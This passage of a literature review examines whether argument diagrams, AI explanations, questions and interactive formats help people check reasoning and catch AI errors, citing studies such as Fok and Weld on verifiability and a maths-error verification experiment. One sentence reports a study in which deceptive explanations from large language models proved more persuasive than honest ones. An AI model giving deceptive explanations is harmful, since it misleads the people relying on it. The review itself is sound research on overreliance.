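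Readers' judgments might well change, but this wording also changes the argument. A forecaster can be less accurate than a rival without being untrustworthy. If more readers then sided with BBB, the cause could be the stronger claim about AAA rather than a clearer presentation. A fair comparison would keep the claim the same and change only its order or phrasing.

Cerutti's more basic point is that the texts left out both the step from each forecast to its conclusion and the reasoning that settled the conflict. A fuller text would explain that the forecasts are incompatible and that BBB's greater accuracy is a reason to conclude tentatively that it will not rain. The 2014 experiment therefore tested how people settle a conflict between two sources, and left open whether a written-out argument would have helped them. In 2019, Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman called the results of studies comparing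 formal argumentation with human reasoning "far from conclusive".

### What professionals thought of two tools

Crowd workers have no stake in whether it rains in an invented place, so it is useful to also study people who use arguments at work. In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) asked six expert analysts from Britain and the United States to evaluate CISpaces, the predecessor of the report-writing tool CISpaces.org. The analysts watched a ten-minute video of someone using CISpaces, then rated 35 items on a five-point scale and answered 17 open questions.

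Most ratings were favourable. The analysts agreed the tool was relevant to their work and would make analyses more robust. One valued having a colleague's reasoning "documented for others to follow", and another thought the diagrams would let everyone see where there were problems. All six said automatically generated reports would be very useful.

The analysts worried mainly about time. One expected building the diagrams to make the work take ten times as long. Another thought the tool might be better for training.

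One analyst also said that a single piece of information often reaches analysts in several versions, which they mistake for independent pieces. A readable argument could help prevent this mistake by naming the original source of each claim.

The study did not measure performance, although the paper's abstract claims that the methods in CISpaces "advance performance in intelligence analysis". The analysts did not use the tool to analyse anything and had no errors to find. The study also used statistics to explore what would make analysts want to adopt CISpaces. Some of the results were odd, such as a negative link between ease of use and usefulness. Toniolo and colleagues blame the tiny sample and treat these results as tentative.

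A newer tool, GroundWork, uses a language model to divide documents into claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, which the user can rearrange and dispute. Vink, Kim and colleagues (*GroundWork*, 2026) showed it to a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunology researcher. Each session lasted about an hour and combined an interview with a guided demonstration.

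All four recognised these parts of an argument from their own work, but they gave reasons to doubt that one presentation would suit everyone. The attorney usually starts with a claim and looks for material that supports it, while the data analyst gathers information first and forms a conclusion from it. The data analyst was also wary of letting the system build the argument, because they came to understand the documents by building it themselves.

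The professionals also cared about details of the sources that support and attack links leave out. The attorney wanted to know which court had made a ruling and how recently, and the immunologist whether a paper had passed peer review. Two pieces of evidence can support the same claim but deserve very different weight, so labelling both "support" omits what these readers would check first.

Vink and colleagues recruited the four participants through their own professional networks and did not compare GroundWork with any other tool. They note that the study does not show how well people perform tasks with GroundWork. They also warn that readers should examine a coherent argument structure and not take it as evidence that the reasoning is sound.

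### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's recommendation. They count decisions as improved when the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose a program reports that the maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, you have to trust the program or solve the maze yourself. If the program also highlights a route, you can trace it in a few seconds and save your effort for the mazes where the route runs into a wall. This can improve your results even if the program is less accurate than you are. A certificate that a number is prime works the same way, since checking the certificate is much easier than finding it.

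Many explanations describe how a program reached its conclusion without helping readers judge whether the conclusion is right. For example, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that most influenced its prediction, but a judge cannot tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 tasks from earlier studies:

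| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only the recommendation and a confidence score |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but it includes only five successes. Fok and Weld also decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

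On this theory, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation accurately describes what happened inside the system. Fok and Weld accept that such a description may still help with debugging or predicting how the system will handle new cases.

Most arguments let readers verify a conclusion only partially. A bad argument does not show that its conclusion is false, just as a highlighted route that runs into a wall does not show that the maze has no exit. A valid route proves that there is an exit, but even a good defeasible argument does not prove its conclusion.

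Some premises in an argument are easier to verify than others. A reader of the debt debate can look up whether South Korea encouraged saving, but not whether people need discipline. The weather text gave readers nothing they could check to confirm that BBB was more accurate, so it is not surprising that many withheld judgment.

### Questions instead of explanations

If verification matters, we also need a way to get readers to do it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 participants to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They compared no feedback, a direct explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and the same kind of information reworded as a question.

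In the example of the neighbour who gives dental advice, which is not from the study, a direct explanation would be "This does not follow, because your neighbour is not an expert on teeth." A question would be "If your neighbour says that the tooth has to come out, does it follow that it does?"

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, participants recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often when an AI system asked them questions than when they received direct explanations or no feedback. According to the project page, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

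A statistically significant improvement may still be small. The reported gain also concerns only flawed statements, and readers would reject more of those if they had simply become more suspicious. Ruling this out would require checking that they did not also reject more valid statements.

The result still adds to Fok and Weld's theory. An explanation that allows verification may do little unless something prompts the reader to verify. Readers in every condition could have checked the logic, since the statement contained everything they needed. Yet questions worked better than direct explanations, even though the explanations came from a system that was never wrong. This is probably because readers can accept an explanation without thinking, whereas a question leaves them to do the reasoning.

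Because the system was always right, the study could not show whether questions help people catch the system's mistakes. *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer, because its participants received both correct and incorrect suggestions. They made decisions with AI support, first without and then with an added feature. When the feature was a set of reflective questions, people became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones. But the paper warns that questions can add mental effort and lead people to overthink or reject good advice. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers, but also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with a system's actual users.

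These findings are encouraging for critical questions but may not apply to them. In Danry's study, each question was based on an always-correct assessment of the statement, so it could direct the reader to what mattered. A program that lists open critical questions has no such assessment, so it can show that nobody has asked about the neighbour's expertise, but not that the answer would undermine the argument.

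*Is That Clear?* reports earlier research in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This is a problem for chatbots that reveal a premise or an objection only when asked, because a good first explanation may satisfy readers before they ask about either.

Any benefit may also end when the help does. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) measured people's judgment during conversations with an AI system and later without it. The conversations reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not make them better at judging new claims on their own.

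### Finding planted mistakes

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well people check step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. Each of the 125 participants reviewed ten solutions, decided whether each was correct and, if not, picked out the wrong step. The errors were of nine types, including wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units.

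Each participant saw the solutions in one of four formats:

| Format | Errors found | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive lines of simplified code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

All four formats contained the same reasoning, so the presentation affected how well people checked it. The theory of verifiability alone would not predict these differences.

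The diagram did best, which is some evidence against the claim that prose is the better way to present formal arguments. But interactive text achieved more than half of the diagram's advantage over ordinary text. That format kept the original problem in view, summarised the key facts, showed matching quantities in the same colour and presented one step at a time. A program that writes arguments could copy all of these features, for instance by showing each premise beside the passage it came from.

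Maths errors are easier to establish than errors in defeasible arguments, since a sum is either right or wrong. The participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, and the solutions came from a collection with nine faulty solutions for every correct one. People who expect a system to be right will probably look less carefully.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made the wrong decision significantly more often than people who saw no suggestion, whether it came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

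Expertise gave some protection when the AI supplied only a label. Tutors followed it into error 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for crowd workers. When the suggestion came with written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. This does not prove that they were equal, but it suggests that a plausible written argument may weaken the advantage of knowing the subject.

People notice some faults in written arguments. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested 589 participants and found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but that participants found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid. Readers can see a faulty inference in the text itself, but they can't always tell a false premise from a true one by reading it.

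Programs such as GAAR add premises to make an argument valid. This removes the kind of fault that readers seem able to notice, but moves the weakness into one of the added premises. Readers might find the weakness more easily there, because it has its own sentence, or they might be reassured by the argument's formal validity.

Sources could help readers spot false premises. *Is That Clear?* reports a study in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject more of its incorrect answers. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a source gives readers something to verify, which a fluent explanation may not.

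### Testing unstated premises and open questions

The studies differ so much in their participants, materials and measures that their results cannot simply be added together:

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren | 161 crowd workers | Texts written by hand | Agreement with the formal verdict |
| Toniolo and colleagues | 6 expert analysts | A video of a working prototype | Opinions of the tool |
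| Vink and colleagues | 4 professionals | A guided demonstration of a working system | Opinions and working habits |
| Danry and colleagues (2023) | 204 people | Feedback that was always correct | Recognising flawed statements |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 people | Machine-written solutions with planted errors | Finding the system's errors |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors and crowd workers | AI suggestions, some of them wrong | Following wrong suggestions |

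The two studies of working argumentation tools had ten expert participants in total, and neither measured whether they found mistakes. The studies that measured error-finding or overreliance did not use text generated from formal arguments. None of the six studies isolated the effect of showing readers an unstated premise or an open critical question.

GroundWork's paper illustrates how showing an unstated premise might help. In one scenario, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer treatment improves patients' outcomes. The system finds 16 pieces of supporting evidence and four opposing ones, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The argument needs the premise that results in mice carry over to patients, which none of the papers states. GroundWork displays this premise separately and marks it as inferred. The researcher then limits the claim to mice. Consistent with this, a clinical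 trial in the same collection had found no additional benefit for patients. Vink and colleagues wrote the scenario, so it is not evidence that real researchers would notice the premise.

An experiment could test this with two arguments about a tooth, one based on a dentist's advice and the other on a neighbour's. One group of readers would see only the stated parts of each argument. A second group would also see the unstated premise that the adviser is an expert on teeth, and a third would see the stated parts with that premise posed as an open question. The experimenters would record how often each group rejected each argument.

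Both arguments are necessary to distinguish better checking from greater suspicion. Suppose that showing the premise raised rejections of the neighbour's advice from 60% to 80%. Readers would be checking better if rejections of the dentist's advice stayed at about 10%, but would only have become more suspicious if those rejections also rose, to 30%.

The experiment should also record how long people take. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments might take longer than working without the system, and how easily people can find and fix its mistakes. They point out that current benchmarks leave both questions open because they mostly score isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments accurately.
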